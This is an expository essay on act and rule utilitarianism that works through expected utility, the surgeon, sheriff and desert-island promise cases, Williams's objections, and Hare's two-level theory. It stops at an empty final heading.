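# Act and rule utilitarianism: whether judging by rules avoids the bad acts that judging case by case approves

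## The two theories and how each defines a right act

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories according to which right and wrong ultimately depend on how well lives go. Act utilitarians judge each act by comparing its effects with those of the other acts the person could have done. Rule utilitarians judge acts by the set of moral rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted it. Both views belong to consequentialism, the wider family of theories that judge by how good the consequences are, whether or not well-being is the only good. Many philosophers conduct the same debate under the names "act consequentialism" and "rule consequentialism".

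### What utilitarians add up

Well-being is whatever makes a life go well for the person living it. The classical utilitarians took it to be pleasure and the absence of pain. Later writers have proposed the satisfaction of desires, or a list of goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. The dispute between act and rule utilitarianism arises on any of these accounts, but it does depend on the idea that well-being can be added up. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) explains, a utilitarian counts a benefit to one person exactly as much as an equal benefit to anyone else, and then adds all the benefits and harms together.

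In the entry's example, 10,000 people have 1 unit of well-being each and 100,000 others have 10 units each, for a total of 1,010,000. An alternative would raise the first group to 8 units each and lower the second to 9, for a total of 980,000. Many people would think the second arrangement better. A utilitarian prefers the first because its total is larger, regardless of how the well-being is distributed.

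Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, points out that the sum also includes every being capable of well-being, near or far, now or in the remote future. Plato's dialogues still please some students and bore others, so the exact value of what he did more than two thousand years ago keeps changing.

### The two criteria

Suppose a woman has seven acts open to her. For each one, picture the whole world that would follow if she did it, add up the well-being in that world, and rank the seven worlds. If one world comes out on top, the act that leads to it is her duty and the other six are wrong. If several tie for first place, she may do any of the acts that lead to them. That is Eggleston's way of laying out the theory, and it disposes of one common complaint, that nobody could ever finish maximizing well-being. She has to do the best she can with the options in front of her, and she does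 not have to bring about the best world imaginable. The criterion is then:

*Act utilitarianism:* an act is right if and only if no available alternative has better consequences for total well-being.

An act utilitarian cares about an act's other features, such as whether it is a felony, betrays someone or has a selfish motive, only so far as they affect how well lives go.

Rule utilitarians keep the sum but apply it somewhere else:

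*Rule utilitarianism:* an act is wrong if and only if the code of rules with the best consequences forbids it.

A code here is a complete set of moral rules. The rule utilitarian assesses a code as a whole, by the consequences of people in general accepting it. These may be very different from the consequences of one person following it on one occasion.

Eggleston's opening example shows how the two criteria can lead to different judgements. A doctor gives a lethal injection to a patient who has a painful terminal disease and sincerely asks to die. An act utilitarian compares the injection with the doctor's other options, such as giving stronger pain relief or refusing. The law against it matters only through its effects. The doctor may lose her licence, for example, and her later patients may lose a good doctor. The injection is right if it still leaves at least as much well-being as any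 other option would have.

A rule utilitarian compares codes of rules instead. One code might forbid doctors from ever killing, another might allow it under safeguards, and a third might leave it to each doctor's judgement. Which code would do best is a hard empirical question. It might be the strict prohibition, because doctors misjudge such cases and patients would otherwise come to fear hospitals. In that case the injection was wrong, even if this doctor judged her patient's case correctly and nobody else ever hears of it.

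### When nobody can know the outcome

Under both criteria, "consequences" could mean either the ones that actually follow or the ones a person could expect. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart imagined someone who, in 1938, saves a drowning stranger who turns out to be Adolf Hitler. If actual consequences decide, the rescue was wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* explains that utilitarians who accept this verdict judge the act separately from the person, so the rescuer did the wrong thing but deserves no blame for it. Others find it odd to make right and wrong depend on facts that nobody could have known, and judge the rescue by its foreseeable results.

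The philosopher Frank Jackson put the strongest case for the second group in 1991. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill can't tell which is which. Surely she should prescribe A. Yet A is the only drug she knows is not the best. If she chose the drug most likely to turn out best, she would have to pick B or C, each of which has an even chance of curing John completely or killing him.

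What Jill needs is a way to weigh how good each outcome would be against how probable it is. Expected utility does this. List the possible outcomes of an act, give each a number for its value (its utility), multiply each number by the probability of that outcome, and add up the products:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*O*, if *a*) × U(*O*)

Here *a* is the act, *O* runs over its possible outcomes, P is probability and U is utility. Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, assign John's death a utility of −100, a perfect cure +100 and partial relief +90. Drugs B and C then each have an expected utility of (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −100) = 0. If drug A is sure to bring partial relief, its expected utility is 90.

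In that version no single drug is likely to be the best. Greene and Levinstein (2020), in *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*, adapt the case so that one is. Drug X gives safe, partial relief. Drug Y will very probably cure the patient, but carries a real risk of killing him on the spot. Y will probably turn out better than X, but prescribing it still looks like a serious mistake. Choosing whatever will probably turn out best ignores how bad the outcome could be if it doesn't. With the same utilities as before and a 90 per cent chance of a cure, Y's expected utility is (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × −100), or 80, which is less than X's 90. Y would need a better than 95 per cent chance of a cure to overtake X. Even that threshold is too low, because these utilities understate how bad death is. Death falls 200 short of a perfect cure and partial relief falls 10 short, so dying counts as only twenty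 times as bad as keeping a milder rash, and it is surely far worse than that. If death is given a utility of −10,000, Y is the better choice only when the risk of death is below about one in a thousand.

Not everyone agrees that the doctor's case settles what makes an act right. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, sides with expected consequences but grants that the example is not an argument by itself, because Fred Feldman described a similar case in 1986 and insisted that the right treatment was the one that would in fact work best. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, adds that expected utility is, if anything, harder to work out than actual utility. A real doctor in Jill's position could prescribe any of some 24,000 drugs, in various doses and combinations, and would need to assign a value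 and a probability to each of the thousands of possible outcomes of each choice. This is a good reply to anyone who turned to expected utility hoping for an easy method, but it doesn't show that Jill should gamble with B or C.

Rule utilitarians face the same choice, between the code that would in fact do the most good and the code with the highest expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on their theory favours the second, arguing that wrongness is tied to blame and that nobody deserves blame for following rules whose bad results were unforeseeable. The choice matters less to the dispute between act and rule utilitarians than one might expect, because the usual examples against act utilitarianism involve an agent who knows what will happen, so actual and expected consequences are the same.

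### Criterion and procedure, compliance and acceptance

Feldman's complaint about the 24,000 drugs depends on a distinction that R. Eugene Bales drew in 1971 between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right or wrong, whether or not anyone can apply it. A decision procedure is the method a person uses to decide what to do. The two can differ without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* compares this to investing, where total return makes an investment good, but the best way to invest may be to buy an index fund instead of trying to pick winners. Bentham did not expect people to calculate pleasures and pains his way before every moral judgement.

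An act utilitarian can therefore tell people to keep their promises without calculating the consequences each time, as defenders of "two-level" views do. The two theories are easy to confuse because they may recommend much the same rules. They disagree when someone follows a good rule on an occasion when breaking it would have done more good. The act utilitarian says that this person acted wrongly, though perhaps blamelessly, while the rule utilitarian says that the act was right, provided the rule belongs to the best code.

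A further distinction, between complying with a rule and accepting it, applies only to rule utilitarianism. People comply with a rule when they do what it requires, for whatever reason. To accept it, they must also have the beliefs, motives and reactions that go with it, such as guilt when they break it and resentment when others do. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because a policeman is watching complies with a rule against cheating but does not accept it.

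A code's value can change when it is judged by acceptance rather than compliance, because accepting a rule has effects that no act of compliance produces. Suppose everyone in a town accepts a rule to testify against anyone who commits an assault. Would-be attackers know this and don't attack anyone, so the town is safer even though nobody ever has to testify. Early rule utilitarians compared codes by the results of compliance, but most later ones compare them by the results of acceptance, which include the reassurance and deterrence that a shared rule provides as well as the acts it leads to.

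### From Berkeley to Hooker

In 1712 the Irish philosopher George Berkeley, defending passive obedience to the sovereign, wrote that the good of mankind should guide the framing of moral rules but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule". He is arguably the first rule consequentialist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Rickless (2016), in *The Nature, Grounds, and Limits of Berkeley's Argument for Passive Obedience*, reports that scholars remain divided, and that some read him as a natural law theorist or an egoist. Bentham in 1789 and Sidgwick in 1874 both stated utilitarianism in terms of acts, though Eggleston suspects they did so partly because nobody had yet set out the alternative clearly. John Stuart Mill, whose *Utilitarianism* appeared in 1861, is harder to classify. He held that people should appeal directly to utility only when "secondary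 principles", the ordinary moral rules, conflict. In 1953 J. O. Urmson argued that Mill justified acts by rules and that earlier critics had misread him as judging each act by its own results, a claim philosophers have debated ever since.

By then the rival theory had begun to take shape. Greene and Levinstein count Roy Harrod, who wrote in 1936, among its early proponents. Such proposals were often called "utilitarian generalization" at the time, but philosophers now keep that term for the view that an act is right if everyone in the same situation doing it would have the best results. Smart attacked the rule-based view in 1956 in "Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism", where "extreme" meant the act version, which he preferred. The American philosopher Richard Brandt introduced the modern labels in 1959 and, in the following decade, made an influential case for judging moral codes by the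 results of their acceptance. Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) built on that work. Later critics usually target its version of the theory, which selects the code with the greatest expected value when the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalizes it.

Brandt and Hooker judge acts by rules to avoid some of act utilitarianism's verdicts. If an act is right whenever no alternative does more good, then murdering someone, convicting an innocent person or breaking a promise is right whenever it does even slightly more good than any alternative. Rule utilitarians hope to condemn such acts while still holding that morality exists to make lives go well. Utilitarians disagree about whether judging by rules avoids the objectionable verdicts, and what drawbacks it has.

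## The case for act utilitarianism and the objection that it approves bad acts

Act utilitarianism implies that murder is right whenever it does slightly more good than the alternatives, so it needs strong arguments in its favour. Its defenders think they have such arguments, but their opponents think a few well-chosen examples outweigh them.

### Arguments for the theory

If well-being is what matters, anyone who knowingly chooses less of it over more seems to owe an explanation. Eggleston separates the steps of this argument, so that a reader can accept or reject them one at a time:

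1. The value of a state of affairs depends only on the well-being in it.
2. It depends on the total amount of well-being, however that total is distributed.
3. An act is right exactly when nothing else the person could have done would have had better consequences.
4. Therefore act utilitarianism is true.

The conclusion follows, so an opponent has to reject a premise. Vallentyne (2006) challenges the first in *Consequentialism* by imagining two worlds. In one, someone who does good deeds has 100 units of well-being and an evildoer has none. In the other, the figures are swapped. The totals are the same, so a utilitarian must call the two worlds equally good. Anyone who prefers the first world thinks that what people deserve matters too. An opponent can object to the second premise on the grounds that the larger total may be shared very unequally. Utilitarians often answer that an extra dollar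 does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so maximizing well-being usually means sharing money out. That is a good answer about money, but equal incomes don't bring equal well-being, since a severely depressed person may have as much money as a cheerful one.

The third premise matters most to the dispute over bad acts. *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (Muñoz 2020) traces much of the theory's appeal to the thought that it is never wrong to make things go best. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they would have the best results, and they call such a prohibition a constraint. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has tried to put the burden of proof on deontologists. He argues that nearly everyone already accepts that people ought to make the world better when they can, so the only question is whether anything needs to be added.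 But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, this won't persuade people who think the objections to consequentialism succeed. If the surgeon's case described below shows that a constraint is needed, then something does need to be added, so Kagan's argument can't be a reason to set the case aside.

Another argument for the same conclusion starts from people rather than states of affairs. Suppose some commuters want a road widened and the residents beside it want it left alone. If each person's claim is as strong as the gain or loss he or she faces, and the claims on each side add up, then settling every such conflict in favour of the stronger side is the same as maximizing total well-being. Eggleston notes that more of the major utilitarians, including Bentham and Mill, have argued from people's claims than from states of affairs, perhaps because this makes the theory a way of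 respecting individuals.

The weak point of act utilitarianism is that it adds up different people's gains and losses. T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To rescue him, the station would have to shut off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. If enough people are watching, their small disappointments add up to more than Jones's agony, and the act utilitarian has to leave him until the match ends. Scanlon says that Jones should be rescued at once, however many viewers there are. No viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his, and it is hard to see why many trivial complaints should combine to outweigh it. John Rawls had such cases in mind when he wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously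 the distinction between persons".

Act utilitarians also argue that their theory is simple and complete, because a single principle covers every choice, including those where ordinary rules conflict or don't apply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the theory makes moral questions matters of fact. If there is only enough medicine for one of two sick people, it is often clear which of them is suffering more, and therefore who should get it. But the theory is complete in this way only if well-being can be measured precisely and compared between people, and Vallentyne doubts that this is possible even in principle. Simplicity alone is also not much of a reason to accept a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas, which is just as simple and much easier to apply.

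The argument from exceptions is better. Kant held that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding, and few people agree with him. Act utilitarians can explain why lying is usually wrong and why it isn't wrong in this case. Many deontologists also allow exceptions but find it harder to explain them. They may say that it is wrong to kill one person to save five but permissible to kill one to save a million, without saying where the line falls or why it falls there. Act utilitarians draw the line where the good begins to exceed the harm.

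A deontologist could answer that there is a real limit on when a promise may be broken, even if it is vague, and that act utilitarianism sets a precise limit in the wrong place. W. D. Ross, a Scottish moral philosopher, made this point in 1930. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. Act utilitarianism implies that the promiser should break it. Ross thought that only a much larger difference could justify this. Act utilitarianism therefore explains why promises have exceptions, but it allows far more of them than most people would accept.

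### The surgeon, the sheriff and the secret promise

Ross's example is mild. The best-known case against act utilitarianism concerns five hospital patients who will each die without a transplant. One needs a heart, another a liver, and so on. A sixth man has come in for routine tests, and his tissue happens to match all five. A surgeon could kill him and share out his organs. For this to have the best consequences, quite a lot has to be true:

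- A specialist is on hand to do the transplants, and nothing else would save any of the five.
- All five recover, and their lives go about as well as the sixth man's would have gone.
- Nobody finds out where the organs came from, and the surgeon escapes punishment.
- The additional survivors don't make an overcrowded world worse.
- The surgeon knows all this with high probability, although many colleagues have to help with the operation.

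Given all this, act utilitarianism says that the surgeon would do wrong by sending the sixth man home.

H. J. McCloskey, an Australian critic of utilitarianism, described a small-town sheriff whose only way to prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people is to frame an innocent man and have him executed. The story must rule out any other way of calming the town, such as calling for reinforcements or catching the real culprit. The townspeople must believe the verdict, the real culprit must never do anything to discredit it, and the sheriff needs excellent evidence that nobody will discover what he did. McCloskey can also answer the objection that the sheriff is certain to kill a man and is only guessing about the riots, by making the evidence about the riots equally strong.

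The example of the secret promise comes from Smart (1956), a defender of act utilitarianism. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, he supposes that he has promised a friend, dying on a desert island, to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. Once rescued, he sees that a hospital could do more good with the money. His friend is dead and nobody else knows of the promise, so breaking it can't weaken anyone's faith in promises. Smart also counts the effects on himself. He would become slightly less reliable, and he would have to lie whenever anyone asked what his friend had wanted, which he would dislike. The gift to the hospital is right only if the good it does outweighs these bad effects. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, the dead man's frustrated wish may have to be counted too.

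The promise case damages act utilitarianism much less than the other two, because many people will side with the hospital. Smart later even used it as an argument for the theory. Smart and Williams (1973) take opposite sides of the question in separate essays in *Utilitarianism*. In Smart's essay, the hospital buys an X-ray machine, and he asks whether anyone could object without being heartless, given the patients with painful tumours whom the money could save.

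### What the cases are meant to prove

Each case supports an argument of the same form:

1. If act utilitarianism is true, then a certain act would be right in certain circumstances.
2. That act would be wrong in those circumstances.
3. Therefore act utilitarianism is false.

The argument is valid, and one good case is enough to refute act utilitarianism. The case doesn't have to be likely, or ever to have occurred, because act utilitarianism is a claim about what would make any possible act right. The second premise rests on a moral conviction that most people hold firmly, so the argument also assumes that such convictions are good evidence. Act utilitarians can reply directly by denying either that the act would really do the most good or that it would be wrong.

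Some consequentialists have tried to avoid the argument by changing what counts as a good outcome. If one killing is worse than five deaths from natural causes, the surgeon makes things worse by operating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this proposal with a series of revised cases. Suppose the five are dying because other people tried to murder them. If they die, there will have been five killings rather than one, so operating again has the better outcome. The consequentialist might then say that each person should regard the killings he or she commits as especially bad. But suppose the surgeon herself wounded the five. If they die, she will have killed five people, and if she operates, she will have killed one, so even on this revised view she should operate.

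Once these changes make killings count as bad over and above the loss of life, the theory no longer measures outcomes by well-being alone, so it is no longer act utilitarianism. Muñoz argues that it also loses its main attraction. The idea that it is never wrong to make things go best is compelling because it is concerned only with how things turn out, and from that point of view it makes no difference whether someone killed a person or let him die.

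### Counting the side effects

A hospital that killed a patient for his organs would cause a scandal, and people afraid of hospitals would die of treatable illnesses. Act utilitarians who give this reply deny the first premise. They agree that the surgeon should not operate, and say that their theory explains why.

The reply can be strong even when discovery is unlikely. The operation saves four lives on balance, so if a scandal would eventually cost 1,000, operating has the higher expected value only if the chance of discovery is below one in 250. No surgeon with a team of nurses and anaesthetists could be that confident of keeping the secret. The sheriff could accept a greater risk because he saves more people. If framing one man prevents 300 deaths, he could accept almost a 30 per cent risk of a scandal that costs 1,000 lives. Smart thinks that the sheriff's exposure would do far more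 harm than that, worse even than hundreds of painful deaths. If so, the sheriff would need to be much surer of keeping his secret.

So a real surgeon or sheriff who reasoned this way would almost certainly be making a mistake by utilitarian standards. But the objection can rest on an imagined case, and McCloskey can always add to the story until the chance of discovery is negligible, as Smart concedes. Vallentyne makes a similar point without an elaborate story. If all the side effects are equal, an act consequentialist must allow someone to torture and kill one innocent person when that is the only way to stop other people from doing the same to two.

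Bernard Williams, who wrote the other half of the 1973 book, thought that utilitarians were too quick to believe in side effects that suited them. For example, it is hard to believe that one lie makes the world at large less truthful, and Williams suspected that nobody would take the idea seriously if it didn't lead to the respectable answer. He examined two effects that utilitarians often mention. The first is the harm that a bad precedent does. If an act is best in its circumstances, copying it in the same circumstances is also best, so the precedent does harm only when people copy the act in different circumstances. People do make that mistake, but not with the secret transplant, because they never hear of it.

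The other is the agent's own distress. The surgeon might be miserable for years afterwards, but one person's misery matters much less than four lives. If she is miserable because she believes she did wrong, she is also mistaken by utilitarian standards. Williams thought there was a strong argument for giving such feelings no weight at all. A utilitarian who counts distress based on mistaken moral beliefs has to count it everywhere, including the distress that a prejudiced majority feels at living near a small and harmless minority. If the majority were large and prejudiced enough, the total could favour removing the minority.

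The reason this reply gives is also flawed, even when it reaches the right answer. If the surgeon must not operate because other patients would be frightened, then better secrecy would make the killing less objectionable. Most people would say the killing is wrong mainly because of what it does to the man he kills. A utilitarian can fairly reply that the calculation counts this man's death as much as anyone else's. But it counts his death as one of six possible losses, which gives him no stronger claim not to be killed than each of the other five has to be saved.

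Williams's examples concern the kind of reason a theory recognises. In the first, Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. As a guest's privilege, their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim declines, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. In the second example, George, a chemist with small children and no work, could have a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

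According to utilitarianism, Jim should shoot and George should take the job. Williams allows that the answer about Jim may be correct. He objects that utilitarians find both answers obvious, because their theory leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do. On a utilitarian view, Jim is as responsible for deaths he could have prevented as for one he causes.

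Jim's case is much easier for a utilitarian than the surgeon's. The villager Jim shoots would have died anyway, and the villagers are begging him to accept, whereas the surgeon's patient would have gone home healthy. One can therefore agree with the utilitarian about Jim, and even find the answer fairly clear, and still think the surgeon would be a murderer.

### Accepting the verdict

Smart instead wrote that a consistent utilitarian has to accept that the sheriff in McCloskey's story ought to frame the innocent man. McCloskey had remarked that Smart alone among contemporary utilitarians was happy to say so. Smart protested at the word "happy" and said he hoped that such a case would never arise. He also thought that people would be right to dislike and fear a sheriff who could do it, since that kind of toughness is dangerous in someone who may also be tempted by his own interests. He added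 that a utilitarian might even prefer to be too squeamish to do the right thing in such a case, and admitted that he would probably keep the desert-island promise.

In the 1956 paper, Smart justifies overriding the common conviction by arguing that ordinary moral opinion is partly superstition and confusion. He cites letters to newspapers about capital punishment as evidence. Philosophers usually test general principles against particular cases and drop a principle that gives the wrong results. By 1973 Smart was inclined to do the reverse, and to test his reactions to particular cases against the most general principle he could find, which for him was benevolence towards everyone. When the two conflicted, his attitude had for some time been "so much the worse for the common moral consciousness".

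Smart admitted that this position has weaknesses. If childhood training explains why people recoil from framing the innocent, it may also explain why some of them find benevolence so compelling. Smart also believed that basic moral principles express attitudes rather than state truths, so he tried to persuade benevolent readers rather than prove anything. Someone like Ross, who thought that people can simply see that certain moral principles are true, need not give way when Smart calls him heartless. Smart also admitted that McCloskey's example moved him some way towards the opposing view.

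Later defenders have argued more specifically that we should distrust these intuitions because they developed in ordinary life, where killing a patient is practically always disastrous. People therefore go on objecting even when a philosopher removes the disaster from the example. This may well be true, but it does little to settle whether the killing is wrong. People's horror at the surgeon hardly changes when they learn that nobody will find out, which is what one would expect whether the horror is a habit unaffected by unusual facts or the killing is wrong for reasons unrelated to being found out.

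An objection to constraints that doesn't presuppose utilitarianism would help Smart's side more, and several philosophers have argued for one. In *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, Huemer (2009) argues that constraints can forbid each of two acts whose combination is permissible. Suppose two prisoners are in pain and there are two dials. The first dial gives prisoner A one more unit of pain and relieves prisoner B of two. The second gives B one more unit and relieves A of two. If it is wrong to harm one person to spare another a somewhat greater harm, it is wrong to turn either dial. Yet turning both leaves each prisoner one unit better off. A deontologist could reply that the two turns belong to a single plan that harms nobody on balance, and that the constraint applies to the plan, but would then have to explain when separate acts count as one.

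Chappell (2022), in *Preference and Prevention*, asks which outcome a deontologist should prefer when five people are each about to commit a murder and someone could prevent all five by killing an innocent sixth person (a case also used in *The Cost of Constraints*, 2021). Chappell argues that if the constraint against killing matters, we should want people to respect it, and so we should prefer the five murders to the single killing that prevents them. But the attempt might fail, so that all six people die. A failed attempt is much worse than a successful one, because five more people are dead. If even the successful attempt is worse than the five murders, then the failed attempt must be worse than the five murders by more than the value of five lives, even though it involves only one more killing. So a deontologist must either treat that killing as worse than five others or say that it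 doesn't matter much whether the five are saved. A deontologist can avoid this choice by denying that a constraint on what people do also determines what onlookers should hope for. An onlooker might then hope that someone kills the sixth person and still condemn her for it, which Chappell thinks would leave the constraint with little importance.

The most recent version of this kind of argument is *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), which defends a paper by the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk. A train is about to kill two people, and pushing a third off a bridge would stop it. Deontologists usually say that pushing is wrong. Now suppose that A, B and C are shut in suitcases, one on the bridge and two on the track, and nobody knows who is where. Each has a one in three chance of surviving if nobody pushes and a two in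 three chance if somebody does, so all three have reason to want the push. A deontologist who forbids it is defending a constraint that, as far as anyone can tell, goes against everyone's interests. A deontologist who permits it seems committed to saying that the push would become wrong if someone opened the suitcases, whoever turned out to be on the bridge.

The blog post's claim that deontologists have no plausible answer seems too strong. They can say that the push is acceptable while all three people stand to gain from it, but not once it would use a particular person who can only lose. The surgeon's patient is such a person from the start. Still, this answer has a real weakness, because it makes the rightness of the act depend on ignorance in a way that many people will find odd.

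Together, these arguments give someone who already leans towards act utilitarianism a better reason than Smart had for distrusting the common verdict on the surgeon. But they address only whether it can be wrong to do what is best, not whether the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, so they don't help the act utilitarian defend leaving Jones in the transmitter room.

### The complaint that the theory asks too much

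Critics also complain that act utilitarianism forbids innocent acts. If only the best act is right, it is wrong to spend $100 replacing dirty but serviceable shoes when a charity could use the money to save a life. It is also wrong to watch television on almost any evening, since there is nearly always something more useful to do. Vallentyne distinguishes the complaint that the theory constantly requires people to sacrifice their own interests from the complaint that it leaves them almost no room to favour their children or friends over strangers.

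The argument has the same form as the one about the surgeon, and some utilitarians again accept the conclusion. Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries should keep giving until giving more would hurt them more than it helped anyone else. This is easier to believe than the claim that a surgeon should kill a patient, because many people already suspect that they ought to give more than they do.

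Others lower the standard, so that an act is right if its consequences are good enough, even when something better was possible. This makes the theory less demanding, but it doesn't protect the surgeon's patient and may leave him worse off. If an act is good enough whenever its outcome is no worse than that of doing nothing, the surgeon is permitted, side effects aside, to kill one healthy man to save only one other.

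## Separating what makes an act right from how to decide

Most act utilitarians prefer to keep the standard that only the best available act is right, but they distinguish this criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. They say that anyone who tried to work out which act is best would usually do less good than someone who followed ordinary moral rules. On this view, a surgeon who starts calculating whether to kill a patient for his organs is making a mistake, whatever answer she gets.

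### Why calculating usually does less good

Feldman's example of 24,000 drugs shows how much a person may need to know to find the act with the highest expected utility. Hooker (2020) adds in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that people very often lack some of this information and sometimes can't get it.

Even when the information exists, getting it may take more time or effort than it is worth. Hooker imagines choosing between two cheap bicycles for the ride to work. They differ only slightly, and until he buys one he has to walk, which takes 45 minutes longer each day. If he spent sixty working days on research, he would lose 45 hours, which is more than the slightly better bicycle is worth to him.

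Thinking takes time, and the time needed grows quickly with the number of people involved. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes a moral problem as a network of people and the influences between them. If everyone can affect everyone else, a full description of ten people has 100 parts (the ten people and 90 influences), and one of a hundred people has 10,000. Someone with limited time must therefore either leave people out or stop tracing the effects sooner.

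People also make mistakes, which tend to be in their own favour. R. M. Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, calls this "cooking" our moral thinking. A man who could get out of trouble by lying finds it easy to believe that the lie will do him a lot of good and hardly hurt anyone else, when an impartial observer would see that the indirect harm is much greater.

Finally, there is often no time to deliberate. Peter Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, points out that some emergencies require a very quick response, so it makes sense to train oneself to help at once. Someone with this habit will occasionally do harm that a moment's thought would have prevented. But a habit of hesitating would do more harm overall, and nobody can learn to be quick only when quickness is best. Deciding how long to deliberate doesn't help, because that decision also takes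 time, and so does deciding how long to spend on it.

All these problems matter most when a mistake is expensive. Suppose that when a surgeon judges that killing a patient would do the most good, she is right one time in ten. A correct judgement gains 4 lives and a mistaken one costs 50, because the transplants fail or the public finds out and stops going to hospital. The expected value of acting on such a judgement is:

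(0.1 × 4) − (0.9 × 50) = −44.6 lives

A surgeon who always refuses does much better. She gives up four lives in one case out of ten and avoids losing 50 in each of the others. With these stakes, acting on her judgement would be worthwhile only if she were right more than about 93 per cent of the time.

A surgeon could be an excellent judge and still be right only one time in ten when she concludes that she should kill a patient for his organs. Suppose she has 10,000 opportunities to do so, and killing would really be best in just one of them. If she recognizes that case and misjudges only nine of the others, she is correct more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Yet she concludes ten times that she should kill, and she is mistaken in nine of them. When the exceptions to a rule are this rare, even a small rate of error produces more false exceptions than real ones.

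If expected consequences determine what is right, and the surgeon knows her record, all ten killings are wrong by the act utilitarian's own criterion. If actual consequences determine what is right, one of the ten would be right, but she can't tell which, so she should still refuse every time.

Nearly all consequentialists agree with Hooker that people should normally follow familiar rules against assault, theft, lying and promise-breaking, look after their own children and friends, and do some good for other people generally. The philosopher Amanda Askell suggests that calculating consequences is better suited to choosing a career, giving away a large sum or setting government policy. These decisions matter a great deal, people can make them slowly, and weighing their consequences seldom tempts anyone to lie or break a promise.

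The most useful rules turn out to be so close to the ones most people already accept that Williams's suspicion of side effects convenient for utilitarians applies here too. Hooker argues, for example, that children do badly unless someone takes a special interest in them, and that their parents are usually the people most willing to do it. This is a good reason for parents to favour their own children to some extent, but it doesn't show that the best rule would let rich parents spend as much on a child as they now do.

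### Two levels of moral thinking

The English philosopher Hare developed the best-known version of this defence. He imagined an archangel with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who could consider every situation afresh. Hare thought that anyone who makes a moral judgement must be prepared to make the same judgement about any exactly similar situation, including one in which they are in someone else's place. The archangel can therefore accept only judgements that do the best overall for everyone affected, so he always agrees with the act utilitarian.

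At the other extreme is someone who can't think in this way at all and has to learn simple principles from other people. Hare called him the "prole", after the lower class in George Orwell's *1984*. Real people are a mixture of the two. They use what Hare called intuitive thinking when they apply principles they have learned, and critical thinking when they choose those principles or settle conflicts between them. Hare thought that philosophy could give no general answer to how often a person should attempt critical thinking, because it depends on how well that person does it.

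Critical thinkers choose principles for the world as it is. Hare compares this to wearing a seat belt. A belt can make an accident worse, for example by trapping an unconscious driver in a burning car. But if belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 per cent, a driver who wants to avoid injury should always wear one. Rejecting a moral principle because of a bizarre example is the same mistake as refusing to wear a belt because of the burning car.

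The best principle to accept may not be the one that would do the most good if everybody complied with it perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* uses adultery as an example. With perfect compliance, a rule that allowed adultery only when a marriage was already breaking up might do more good than a flat prohibition. But a man who wanted an affair could easily persuade himself that the marriage was breaking up, so accepting the flat prohibition might still have better results.

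Hare did not want people to treat these principles as rules of thumb, which an engineer can ignore without a second thought. In one of his examples, he is smuggling a young woman out of East Germany in his luggage, and the guards ask what is in the trunk. He is sure he ought to lie, but he feels guilty when he does. He thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt, because people who can lie comfortably will do it too often. He says much the same about McCloskey's sheriff and Williams's Jim. Decent people feel repugnance at killing the innocent, there are good utilitarian reasons to raise them that way, and a utilitarian can feel it too.

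Williams and the philosopher J. L. Mackie doubted that one person could think on both levels, because someone who really sees killing a patient as out of the question does not also regard that attitude as a useful way to maximize well-being. Hare answered that a commander in battle can think at once about tactical details, the overall aim of victory and the general principles of war. But a commander follows those principles only as long as they seem the best way to win, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and this is how people treat rules of thumb.

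The example of the border guards doesn't help Hare much either. He feels guilty but tells the lie anyway, whereas the surgeon's repugnance has to stop her from acting on a conclusion she has already reached. It can do this without confusion if she distrusts the conclusion. If she knows that nine out of ten such judgements are mistaken, she has a good utilitarian reason to ignore her own, and she can keep her theory in mind while she refuses. Williams and Mackie's objection is much harder to answer when she has no such doubt and must refuse to do what she is confident would be best.

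### A good character that leads to wrong acts

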